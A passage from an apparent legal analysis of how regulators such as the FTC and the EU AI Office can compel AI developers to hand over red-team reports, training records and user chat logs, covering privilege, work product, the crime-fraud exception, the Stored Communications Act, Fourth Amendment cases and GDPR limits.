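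Lawyer-client privilege can also extend to experts who help the lawyer. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), an accountant employed by a tax law firm refused to tell a grand jury about a client. The Second Circuit compared him to an interpreter. His conversations with the client were privileged if the lawyer needed him to understand the client's finances, but not if the client wanted the accountant's own advice. Red-teaming fits this comparison badly because testers mostly produce new information about the model, and the developer usually wants their expertise at least as much as the lawyer's.

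### Tests with more than one purpose

A developer may order a test partly to get legal advice and partly to decide whether to sell the model. Appeals courts disagree about how to treat such mixed purposes.

In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a former employee accused a defence contractor of defrauding the government in Iraq and asked for the records of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered the company to produce them because defence regulations required it to investigate anyway. The D.C. Circuit overturned the order. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the company could withhold the records if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. In 2018 he applied the same test to an FTC subpoena and let the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim withhold financial analyses that its general counsel had requested, even though executives also used them for business.

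In a 2021 tax case, *In re Grand Jury*, the Ninth Circuit adopted a stricter test based on a communication's primary purpose. It left open whether Kavanaugh's test might apply in very close cases. The Supreme Court agreed to settle what eDiscovery Law's *Privilege or Work Product Protections* describes as a split over "dual-purpose communications". It heard argument but dismissed the case in January 2023 without deciding it.

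The split matters to AI developers because many are headquartered in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. The FTC can ask a court to enforce a CID wherever the company does business, so it may have some choice over which circuit's law applies. A test that served legal advice and the release decision about equally would have a fair chance of protection in Washington, D.C., but a poorer one in San Francisco.

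### What law firms recommend

Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, set out the usual advice. An outside law firm should hire the testers under a letter saying the work will help the firm give legal advice. The developer should use a different vendor for its ordinary tests. The report should connect each finding to a particular law, and only employees who need it to deal with the legal risk should see it. This pattern doesn't suit a general performance test, but it fits a test of whether a hiring model discriminates well, because a lawyer has to say whether the results show a breach of employment law.

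In *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the law firm DLA Piper describes its own method. Lawyers list the laws that the model might cause its owner to break, write prompts meant to produce unlawful answers, and score each answer from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical). Another model then generates thousands of variations on the prompts that worked. A scoring model, trained on the lawyers' judgements, grades the new answers, and the lawyers check a sample of its grades.

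Both pieces serve their authors' business interests. DLA Piper is advertising a service, and Eichen and colleagues, who wrote for the law firm Luminos.Law, say the "clearest path" to privilege is to have outside lawyers perform the tests, though they concede that there are no guarantees. In the last step of DLA Piper's method, the riskiest answers go to the model's developers so that they can add safeguards. This is sensible, but it makes the testing look like ordinary engineering, which isn't privileged.

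Security specialists who spoke at a 2026 conference are blunter in TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*. The consultant Kip Boyle warns that copying lawyers on emails is not enough to establish privilege. David Patariu, a technology lawyer, adds that a company will look as if it is hiding the results if it claims privilege after its engineers have run the test.

### The data-breach cases

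Starting in 2015, Capital One had a contract with the cybersecurity firm Mandiant for help with any data breach. When the bank discovered a large breach in July 2019, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later the bank and the law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant. The agreement covered the same services on the same payment terms, but it put Debevoise in charge and required Mandiant to send its report to the law firm.

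Debevoise then passed the report on, or had others do so. The report reached about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm, according to the law firm Willkie (2020). Capital One paid Mandiant first from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget. It later relabelled the budget payments as legal expenses.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the data breach to customers who had sued the bank (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, 2020). The judge accepted that litigation was very likely when Mandiant began work. But the bank also had to prove that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the prospect of a lawsuit, and Mandiant's contracts from before and after the breach were almost identical. Capital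 One had too little evidence for its claim that an ordinary report would have concentrated on repairs.

The law firm Clark Hill tried a more careful argument. Hackers broke into its systems in September 2017 and published confidential information about a client, the Chinese exile Guo Wengui, who sued the firm. Clark Hill claimed that there had been two separate investigations. Its usual security vendor, eSentire, handled the business side, while the consultants Duff & Phelps, hired by the firm's outside lawyers, helped those lawyers.

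Judge James Boasberg (2021), in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, found little sign of the second investigation. The record of eSentire's work ended two days after the attack began, just as Duff & Phelps arrived, and eSentire never produced any findings. To justify not answering Guo's questions, Clark Hill had also sworn that everything it understood about the attack came from its lawyers and their consultants, which implied that no other investigation had taken place. Clark Hill's leaders, its IT staff and the FBI had all received the report, which included pages of advice on tightening security.

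Boasberg ruled that the report was not work product because Clark Hill would have needed one with or without a lawsuit. He also rejected lawyer-client privilege, reading *Kovel* narrowly, because the firm had wanted Duff & Phelps's cybersecurity expertise more than its own lawyers' advice. His court follows the more generous test for mixed purposes from *Kellogg Brown & Root*, but even that test doesn't protect a report that a company mainly uses to understand and fix a problem.

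*In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021) involved a Pennsylvania convenience store chain that had received alerts about suspicious activity on its network. Its outside lawyers hired the investigation firm Kroll to find out whether anyone had stolen customers' card data, and Kroll gave its report to Rutter's. The company's own witness damaged its case by testifying that he had not expected lawsuits at the time and that Kroll would have done the work anyway. The judge ordered Rutter's to produce the report. She reasoned that a company that doesn't yet know whether it has suffered a breach can hardly be preparing to defend one in court, and that Kroll had supplied facts, not legal advice.

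Target, the American retailer, was able to withhold documents about a 2013 data breach because it had run two separate investigations. One team from Verizon worked for Target and the payment card companies to find out how the hackers got in, and Target gave the results to its customers' lawyers. Another Verizon team worked for a task force that Target's lawyers had set up to help them advise the company. In 2015 a federal judge in Minnesota upheld privilege for nearly all of the second team's work, but made Target hand over updates that its chief executive had sent to the board, because updating the board was ordinary business.

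Boasberg distinguished Target from Clark Hill because Target had run a parallel investigation and circulated its report less widely, and the report did not focus on repairs. Experian, a credit-reporting company, had won in 2017 on similar facts after its lawyers kept the full report from the staff responding to its breach.

These cases give a developer a workable way to protect its lawyers' tests from disclosure, but it has to pay for two sets of tests. The ordinary set has to be good enough to run the business on, and an investigator can demand it. The lawyers' set is also easiest to protect if the engineers who could fix the model never see it in full.

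The closest ruling on tests of an AI model is *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), which protected OpenAI's opponents. Lawyers for a group of authors had prompted ChatGPT to see what it knew about their clients' books. A federal judge in California held that the prompts were work product because they revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case. The authors had to disclose the prompts and answers behind the claims in their complaint, but not the tests they had left out. A developer's lawyers could cite *Tremblay* to protect prompts they wrote themselves to prepare for a lawsuit, but it would help them much less with prompts that engineers wrote before a release.

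### Advice that helps a client do wrong

Lawyer-client privilege doesn't cover a client's request for help in committing or hiding a crime or fraud. Courts differ on how much proof an opponent needs to use this crime-fraud exception. Courts in Washington, D.C. and New York require only probable cause, but the Ninth Circuit held in *In re Napster* (2007) that in civil cases the opponent must show it is more likely than not that the exception applies. The judge can read the documents privately before deciding.

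In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams, in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, applied the exception to four documents about Meta's research on teenagers. The District had sued Meta over harm to young users. Meta had handed over the documents and then tried to take them back as privileged. The documents recorded researchers' accounts of what Meta's lawyers told them between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits. The lawyers had advised the researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work. For example, the lawyers wanted to take out material suggesting that Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers were, because government investigators could use it.

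The District also argued that Meta had waived the privilege when an executive publicly denied that the company buried research it disliked. Williams rejected that argument because the executive had not revealed any legal advice. But she found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed advice in order to obscure its liability, and she ordered it to produce the documents within seven days. She did not decide whether Meta had committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct. Meta said it had not deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

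In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider, accusing Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Two California judges considered the same documents that month and reached the opposite conclusion.

Federal magistrate judge Peter Kang agreed that lawyers' advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly could lose the privilege. But Meta still had versions of the research documents from before and after the advice, and he ordered it to produce them. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains that the plaintiffs could then see every change, so Kang found that Meta had not destroyed any evidence. He left room to reconsider if the earlier versions turned out not to exist. In May, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to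 pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026), Kang similarly ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck that in-house lawyers had wanted changed, but let it withhold the lawyers' messages.

The other judge, in a state court in Los Angeles, held that advice on how to direct research, how to describe it, and whether to publish it stays privileged as long as the client doesn't destroy the evidence or conceal it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice relied on both California rulings in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which urged the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders. The two business groups argued that nearly all advice on reducing legal risk makes a future claim harder to prove, so a test based on "obfuscating" liability could expose most of company lawyers' work.

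The appeals court denied Meta's request for a writ of mandamus, an emergency order to a lower court, on 16 July 2026. Meta could get the writ only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out Williams's conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The decision leaves her order in force without endorsing all of her reasoning.

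Kang's approach is easier to apply, because a judge can check whether the earlier drafts exist. The business groups are also right that "obfuscation" is too vague a standard. But comparing drafts doesn't help when a lawyer persuades a researcher not to run a study. Under the Los Angeles ruling, a lawyer could advise a developer to skip a test because the result might look bad in court, and the advice would normally stay secret. An investigator could still confirm that the developer had never run the test, and ask its engineers why.

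At a later federal trial, the states showed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety to limit its chief executive's legal exposure, according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. A federal judge has also ordered Meta to re-examine its privilege claims for 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

### OpenAI's deleted books

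The dispute over OpenAI's lawyers concerns training records. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, a website that authors suing the company call a "notorious shadow library". OpenAI turned the books into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted them in mid-2022. The authors wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted them.

OpenAI kept changing its explanation for deleting the datasets. In March 2024 its lawyers wrote that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". After the authors suing it asked for more detail, the company said its reasons were privileged, and in June 2025 it tried to withdraw the earlier statement. It later said it had no reasons that weren't privileged. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein said the wavering was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield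 Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived its privilege over lawyers' messages from 2022 about the deletion and about Library Genesis. She thought that the company had disclosed one of the reasons it said were privileged and had kept changing its claims of privilege. She added that OpenAI had also put its good faith in dispute by denying that it had infringed copyright wilfully. According to Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), she considered it improper for the company to use privilege to block every question about its state of mind.

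On 6 February 2026 Stein, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, set her order aside. Stein found that "non-use" was a fact about the datasets and revealed no legal advice, so stating it did not waive privilege. OpenAI had been clumsy, but it had consistently claimed privilege over its conversations with lawyers. Denying wilfulness, which the authors had to prove, was also different from claiming that it had believed its conduct was lawful.

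Under Stein's ruling, OpenAI can contest wilfulness, which can raise damages to $150,000 per work, but it can't have employees testify that they thought the copying was legal unless it is willing to disclose its lawyers' advice on the point. Stein and Wang agreed that the crime-fraud exception did not apply. The authors had not shown probable cause that the messages were meant to further or conceal a crime. OpenAI had also recovered copies of the datasets and handed them over, although the authors say those copies are incomplete. Parties normally can't appeal a ruling of this kind until there is a final judgment.

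A developer under investigation could make the same mistake by telling the FTC that it released a model because its lawyers had approved the tests. If it relied on their approval as a defence, it would probably have to disclose what they said. Merely mentioning that lawyers had looked at the tests should be safe. According to the Department of Justice's excerpts from *Arden Row Assets LLC v. IRS* (2025), a federal judge held that such a statement doesn't imply any intention to reveal the advice.

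### Showing a privileged report to a regulator

A company under investigation may want to give the agency a privileged report to earn leniency, while still withholding it from everyone else. Lawyers call this selective waiver.

In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), Diversified's lawyers had investigated claims that the company bribed other companies' buyers. Diversified gave their report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in response to a subpoena, and another company then sued and asked for it. The Eighth Circuit held that Diversified had waived privilege only as to the SEC, because otherwise companies might stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate misconduct.

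Most other federal appeals courts have refused to follow it. In *In re Qwest Communications International* (2006), a telephone company had given federal investigators more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents under confidentiality agreements. Shareholders asked for the same pages, and the Tenth Circuit allowed them access. The court doubted that companies needed the extra protection to cooperate, since Qwest had cooperated without any assurance that courts would recognise it. The agreements also left the agencies considerable freedom to pass the documents on.

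*In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) arose from a fight over the rights to Superman. A lawyer for the creators' heirs asked prosecutors to investigate the theft of his files. He gave them copies under a promise of confidentiality, in response to a grand jury subpoena he had invited. The Ninth Circuit held that he had waived his clients' privilege. A subpoena does not prevent waiver when the recipient sought it and never objected.

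A developer that receives a real demand should claim privilege and wait for a judge to decide, because if a court orders it to produce the report over its objection, it can argue that it didn't voluntarily waive privilege. Congress has changed the waiver rule for banks that show privileged papers to their supervisors, but no comparable statute covers AI developers that show them to the FTC.

Work product protection is a little harder to lose, because a company normally waives it only by showing the material to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that Dow Chemical could show its lawyers' tax analysis to its auditor without waiving the protection. A developer could use that ruling if it shared work product with an outside evaluator bound to secrecy. The argument would be much weaker for the verifiers in the FRONTIER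 Act, because they would send their reports to the government.

### In-house lawyers in the European Union

In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that advice from a company's own lawyers is not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations. Officials had copied two emails between a manager at Akcros Chemicals and an in-house lawyer at its parent company, Akzo Nobel. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar, whose rules protected his independence. The court still thought that a lawyer who depends on an employer for his salary can't be as independent of it as an outside lawyer.

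Outside lawyers' advice is protected if it concerns the client's rights of defence, but under *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982), the lawyer must be entitled to practise in a member state. On a strict reading, this excludes advice from an American law firm whose lawyers have no European qualification.

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act don't mention lawyers' advice, and no EU court has decided whether *Akzo Nobel* applies to them. It probably does, because the Commission would again be investigating a company that it can fine, and the court's objection to employed lawyers wasn't specific to competition law. Outside lawyers are in a stronger position, because in 2024 the Court of Justice held that EU fundamental rights protect legal consultations in any field of law. A developer would be wise to assume that the AI Office can read its general counsel's memos about a model.

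Privilege would do little to hide a test result in the EU, because providers of models with systemic risk must document their evaluation results even if a lawyer commissioned the test.

### One test result, commissioned two ways

Suppose that testers ask a developer's model 200 times for help breaking into a hospital's network, and it gives working instructions 31 times.

In one scenario, the safety team orders the test three weeks before the release. The testers report to the managers who will decide whether to sell the model, and copy the general counsel. Their report is the release evaluation, item (d) of the example demand. The FTC can obtain it because the company needed the result to run its business and would have ordered the test even if nobody ever sued AI companies. If the general counsel replies with legal advice, the company can withhold that reply as a separate communication.

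In the other version, a hospital has already threatened to sue. An outside law firm hires different testers, chooses the attacks that bear on the hospital's claim, and sends the report only to the general counsel, along with its view of the company's liability. The managers base their decision on the safety team's evaluation instead. This version gives the company its strongest case for withholding item (c), the lawyers' red-team report. It resembles Target's second investigation, and a court would probably let the company withhold the report as work product, and perhaps under lawyer-client privilege too.

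The company could easily undermine that claim. If the safety team cancelled its own evaluation to save money and the managers used the lawyers' report instead, items (c) and (d) would become the same document, putting the company in Clark Hill's position. Emailing the report to fifty engineers would also weaken the claim, as wide circulation weakened Capital One's. If no one had threatened to sue, the work product claim would be much weaker, because a general expectation that AI companies attract lawsuits may not count as a real likelihood of litigation. The company would then need to show that it wanted legal advice, not just a working model.

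Even a successful claim protects only the report and the communications around it. The FTC could require the company to say in writing whether the model had ever given working instructions for attacking a hospital. The company couldn't omit the 31 successes on the ground that it had learned of them from its lawyers' testers. Clark Hill tried that argument, and Boasberg ordered it to answer. The head of safety would have to say what she knew about the model's behaviour, unless her answer might incriminate her, but she could decline to repeat what the lawyers had told her. If the model is on sale, the FTC can also hire its own testers to ask it for such instructions 200 times.

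## Logs that contain users' conversations

An investigator can test a model to see how it answers, but needs the usage logs to find out what answers customers received and how often. Item (e), the sample of users' conversations, is meant to provide this information. Unlike a company's other records, the logs contain the words of people who are not under investigation. They will seldom learn of the demand, so the company has to argue for their privacy. Judges may doubt the company's motives, since it may also want to hide the model's answers.

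Logs of internal tests raise this problem much less, because the people typing are usually staff or contractors. The rules below mainly concern customers.

### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when email was new. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Act makes it a crime to break into communications systems, restricts what providers may disclose, and sets rules for government demands for users' data. It covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process customers' data.

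The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets separate rules for government access to the contents of messages and to data about the account. With an administrative subpoena, an agency can get a customer's name, address, session times, length of service, network address and means of payment. For most other account data, it needs the customer's consent, a warrant, or a court order based on specific facts that show relevance to a criminal investigation. The agency doesn't have to tell the customer that it obtained account data.

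The agency needs a warrant to get the contents of a message that has been in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for contents that a remote computing service holds, the Act also lets the agency use a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer first, though it can sometimes delay the notice.

Courts have since cast doubt on using subpoenas this way. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), as Best Lawyers explains, the Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over emails, and that the Act is unconstitutional where it allows the government to get them without one. The decision binds courts in only four states, but large providers now generally require a warrant everywhere. OpenAI's policy is to disclose users' content to law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent".

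The FTC is a civil agency and can't apply for a criminal search warrant. If the Act covers chatbots, the FTC could use a CID to learn who a developer's customers are and how they pay, but probably not to read the model's replies to them, which are mainly what it needs. The section makes no exception for cases where the provider itself is under investigation.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that this law covers users' conversations with hosted models. Courts have long treated visits to a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end, and have treated search queries as the contents of communications. She sees no reason to treat prompts and answers differently.

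Federal agents seem to think the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot conversations. In 2025 an investigator in a child exploitation case knew a suspect only by username, but the suspect had told him about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes how prosecutors got a warrant that identified the account by that prompt. The agent's affidavit cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may just have copied his usual template.

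Her argument is stronger on whether prompts are contents than on whether a chatbot company is the right kind of provider. In 2005 a federal judge in New York held that the airline JetBlue wasn't an electronic communication service just because customers could book through its website. A chatbot company also answers its customers itself, so it looks more like the recipient of a letter than the post office. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues instead that chat platforms may be both kinds of provider, since they transmit prompts and answers and store them as a history.

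The storage argument is limited by the Act's rule on remote computing services, which protects contents only if the provider holds them solely to store or process them for the customer and has no authority to access them for other services. Many developers train models on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, so whether the Act protects a conversation could depend on a training setting that few people look at. A California appeals court used similar reasoning in 2024 to hold that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act, but the state's supreme court then took up the case, so the appeals court's ruling carries little weight of its own.

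### The third-party doctrine

If the Act doesn't apply, the Fourth Amendment may still protect users. For decades the main obstacle to that protection was the third-party doctrine, which holds that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A broad reading of the doctrine would leave every chatbot conversation unprotected.

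The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had used phone companies' records to trace a robbery suspect's movements over several days. The Court held that this was a search because the records revealed so much and because users hadn't really chosen to share them, since nobody can live a normal life without a phone.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had a warrant ordering Google to identify phones near the scene, and Google eventually gave them three names. The government argued that no search had taken place because users chose to turn on Google's location service and police saw only two hours of data. Justice Elena Kagan rejected both points. She wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", and she compared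 location records to emails, documents and photographs that users regard as their own even when Google stores them. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

A conversation with a chatbot is at least as revealing as an email, so *Chatrie* should considerably strengthen users' claims to privacy. But the Court ruled only on location data, so the question is still open. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to a contrary decision, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches.

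*Chatrie* also matters for civil demands. The dissent argued that an order to produce documents is never a search, and the majority replied that *Carpenter* had already rejected that view. The lenient *Morton Salt* test may therefore be enough to obtain a company's own papers but not its users' conversations. No court has applied this reasoning to a regulator that wants a de-identified sample of conversations to investigate the company.

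Even if users have this right, they can hardly assert it against a demand they don't know about. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that Microsoft couldn't assert its customers' Fourth Amendment rights for them. A company can still bargain for a narrower demand. In *Chatrie*, according to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence, the police first wanted full data on all 19 phones near the bank and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

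### The ChatGPT logs

The most extensive dispute over chatbot logs so far is part of the same copyright litigation as the one over OpenAI's deleted books. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted, which the company normally erased within 30 days.

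OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, but she thought it too early to decide whether the order was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. The two sides later agreed that OpenAI could stop preserving new logs as of 26 September 2025, though it had to keep those it had already set aside.

The publishers wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. The parties disagreed about whether OpenAI had promised the whole sample or only the relevant part. In *Order*, a two-page ruling of 7 November 2025, Wang required OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI had spent two and a half months removing identifying details, and she wrote that it had failed to explain why this work and the court's existing secrecy order weren't enough protection. She also cited a case in which a California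 judge had made Anthropic give music publishers an entire sample of 5 million records.

A week later OpenAI (2025) told Wang that it had offered to run its own search of the sample for text matching the publishers' articles and hand over whatever it found. It compared her order to letting someone who sues Google read strangers' Gmail. In its objection to Judge Stein on 24 November, OpenAI (2025) said that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. Wang found that the publishers had never conceded that figure. She also reasoned that conversations containing none of the publishers' text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.

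Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she had relied on: a reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and the secrecy order. Stein held that she didn't have to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI had cited a case on wiretapped calls, but he found it different because ChatGPT's users had handed over their words voluntarily. That reasoning looks weaker since *Chatrie*, although that case concerned the police, not private litigants.

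Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked the users or even notified them.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Wang told the parties to agree on a way to de-identify the logs.

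In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that the company had misrepresented its ability to search its data and had held de-identified, searchable logs all along (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Their lawyer accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). The main copyright claims were still awaiting a ruling in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

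A regulator could cite Wang's orders to show that a developer can de-identify logs on this scale and that a judge found the result safe enough to share. The orders are much weaker authority on whether the regulator may have the logs at all. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government but not newspapers. Wang's November order doesn't mention the Stored Communications Act, whose rules for agencies wouldn't have applied to the publishers anyway. She was also supervising lawyers who could use the logs only in that litigation, whereas the FTC can share what it collects with other law-enforcement agencies. The publishers could easily show that they needed ChatGPT's answers, because those answers were the alleged infringement, but an agency checking a claim about safety testing might not need any conversations.

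### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company disclose personal data when EU or national law requires it. A valid, binding order for the conversations would normally meet that condition, so the developer wouldn't need users' consent. But the underlying law must be proportionate, and both the developer and the authority must limit the data to what is necessary. Conversations about health, religion or sex need an additional justification, such as a substantial public interest set out in law. The regulation's preamble says that authorities' requests should be reasoned and occasional, and shouldn't cover an entire filing system.

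The Court of Justice applied these limits to an authority in *SS SIA v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022). Latvia's tax office wanted a classified-advertising website to keep supplying the phone numbers of people selling cars. The court held that the tax office could demand data in bulk, but only data it needed for a specific purpose and for no longer than strictly necessary.

When the Commission requests conversations under Article 91 of the AI Act, similar rules limit how large and how personal the sample may be. European users may be no more likely than Americans to hear about the request, because the GDPR lets companies omit an authority conducting a particular inquiry when they tell users who receives their data.

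Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order isn't by itself a legal basis for sending Europeans' data abroad. A developer that received the example demand from the FTC would be wise to leave European users out of the sample or find another legal basis for including them.

### Ways to answer item (e)

Suppose the authority wants to know how often the model gave customers working instructions for breaking into a network.

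A random sample gives a fair picture of ordinary use. The usual formula for its size is n = z²p(1−p)/e², where p is the expected share of conversations with some feature, e is the acceptable error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If p is one half and e is one percentage point, 9,604 conversations are enough, even if the company holds many millions. But random sampling is poor at finding rare events. If the model gives a certain kind of response once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A sample of 20 million would contain about 200, along with nearly 20 million conversations that the authority has no reason to read.

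Filtering finds the rare cases with far less reading. The company searches for certain words or has a model flag suspicious conversations. But whoever chooses the filter largely decides what turns up. OpenAI's proposed text matching would find copied sentences but miss a close paraphrase. A developer that filters with its own safety classifier may miss the attacks the classifier failed to block. The authority can check for missed cases by reading a small random sample of the conversations the filter left out.

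Replacing names with codes, or pseudonyms, lets investigators follow one user across conversations without knowing who it is. This matters if the harm built up over months, as it might with a depressed teenager. But people identify themselves in what they write. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, partly because she had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname. Chatbot users are even easier to identify because they write whole paragraphs about their jobs, families and illnesses.

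Removing more text from the logs makes people harder to identify but can remove the evidence. The publishers complained that OpenAI's billions of redactions had hidden newspapers' names and reporters' bylines, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. In a hacking investigation, an automatic redaction tool might delete the network addresses that show whether the model's instructions were aimed at a real target.

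The company could instead run the authority's queries itself and report only totals, such as 212 matching conversations from 140 accounts. This protects users best, and a total is much less likely than a transcript to count as the contents of a message under the Stored Communications Act. But the authority has to trust the company it is investigating to search properly, and the July motion against OpenAI shows how badly that trust can break down. To check the search, the authority could ask for the search code and a sworn description of the data, or plant test conversations to see whether the search finds them.

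On-site inspection lets officials read the originals without taking copies away, much as the Commission did with Meta's sensitive documents in the virtual data room. It is slow, the company may be able to see what interests the officials, and the officials still read strangers' conversations. Technical errors can also disrupt an inspection. In 2024 the publishers' lawyers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines the company provided, and OpenAI's engineers then accidentally erased much of their work.

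For the example demand, the authority should probably start with totals from queries it wrote itself and check them against a small random sample. It could then ask for the full text of the matching conversations, with pseudonyms for the users, and read them in a secure room. The company would keep the key to the pseudonyms unless the authority had a specific reason to contact a user, such as someone being in danger.

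If the developer objected under the Stored Communications Act, the FTC might get only the totals, not the conversations themselves. It could still ask people who had complained about the model to send in their own conversations, since users are free to share them. Those conversations would show what had gone wrong for these users, but not how common the problems were.

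## Trade secrets when only the regulator sees them

Most of the records in the example demand are about the developer rather than its users, and some would be very valuable to competitors. The data inventory, item (a), could show a rival which sources were worth paying for, and the training-run logs, item (b), could show which expensive experiments to skip. The developer's lawyers will probably mark both as trade secrets, which may prevent competitors and the press from seeing them but will rarely stop the authority from obtaining them.

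### Why the developer must still supply them

US law has no absolute privilege for trade secrets, as the Supreme Court noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979). When a company in a lawsuit objects that a document is secret, the judge usually orders the company to produce it and limits who may read it. The objection is even weaker against an FTC civil investigative demand (CID), because federal law already requires the agency's staff to keep the material confidential. If a developer tells a judge that its logs are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the judge has good reason to require careful handling, but not to let the developer withhold the logs.

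A trade secret normally keeps its legal protection when its owner gives it to officials who must keep it confidential. Such disclosure is more likely to end lawyer-client privilege.

The AI Act follows the same approach. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to any trade secrets in the documentation. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, call this confidentiality "reactive". It restricts what an authority may pass on, but the provider must still supply the information.

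Supporters of compelled disclosure also rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the credit agency would not fully explain the result because it considered its method a trade secret. The court held that the agency had to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which would weigh secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. The case arose under the GDPR, but it is hard to see why a company that lacks the final say over its trade secrets in a dispute with a customer should have it when a regulator asks for them.

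Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that a company can stall an investigation merely by asserting secrecy, because the AI Act has no procedure for settling such disputes. He would give companies 30 days to justify a claim, after which the authority would automatically get access to the records in a secure environment. He is right that the procedure is missing, and a deadline would help. But Article 78 gives companies no right to refuse, and the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that doesn't answer. Delay is a more serious worry with national authorities, which may not have the staff to argue over every document.

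### Which records qualify

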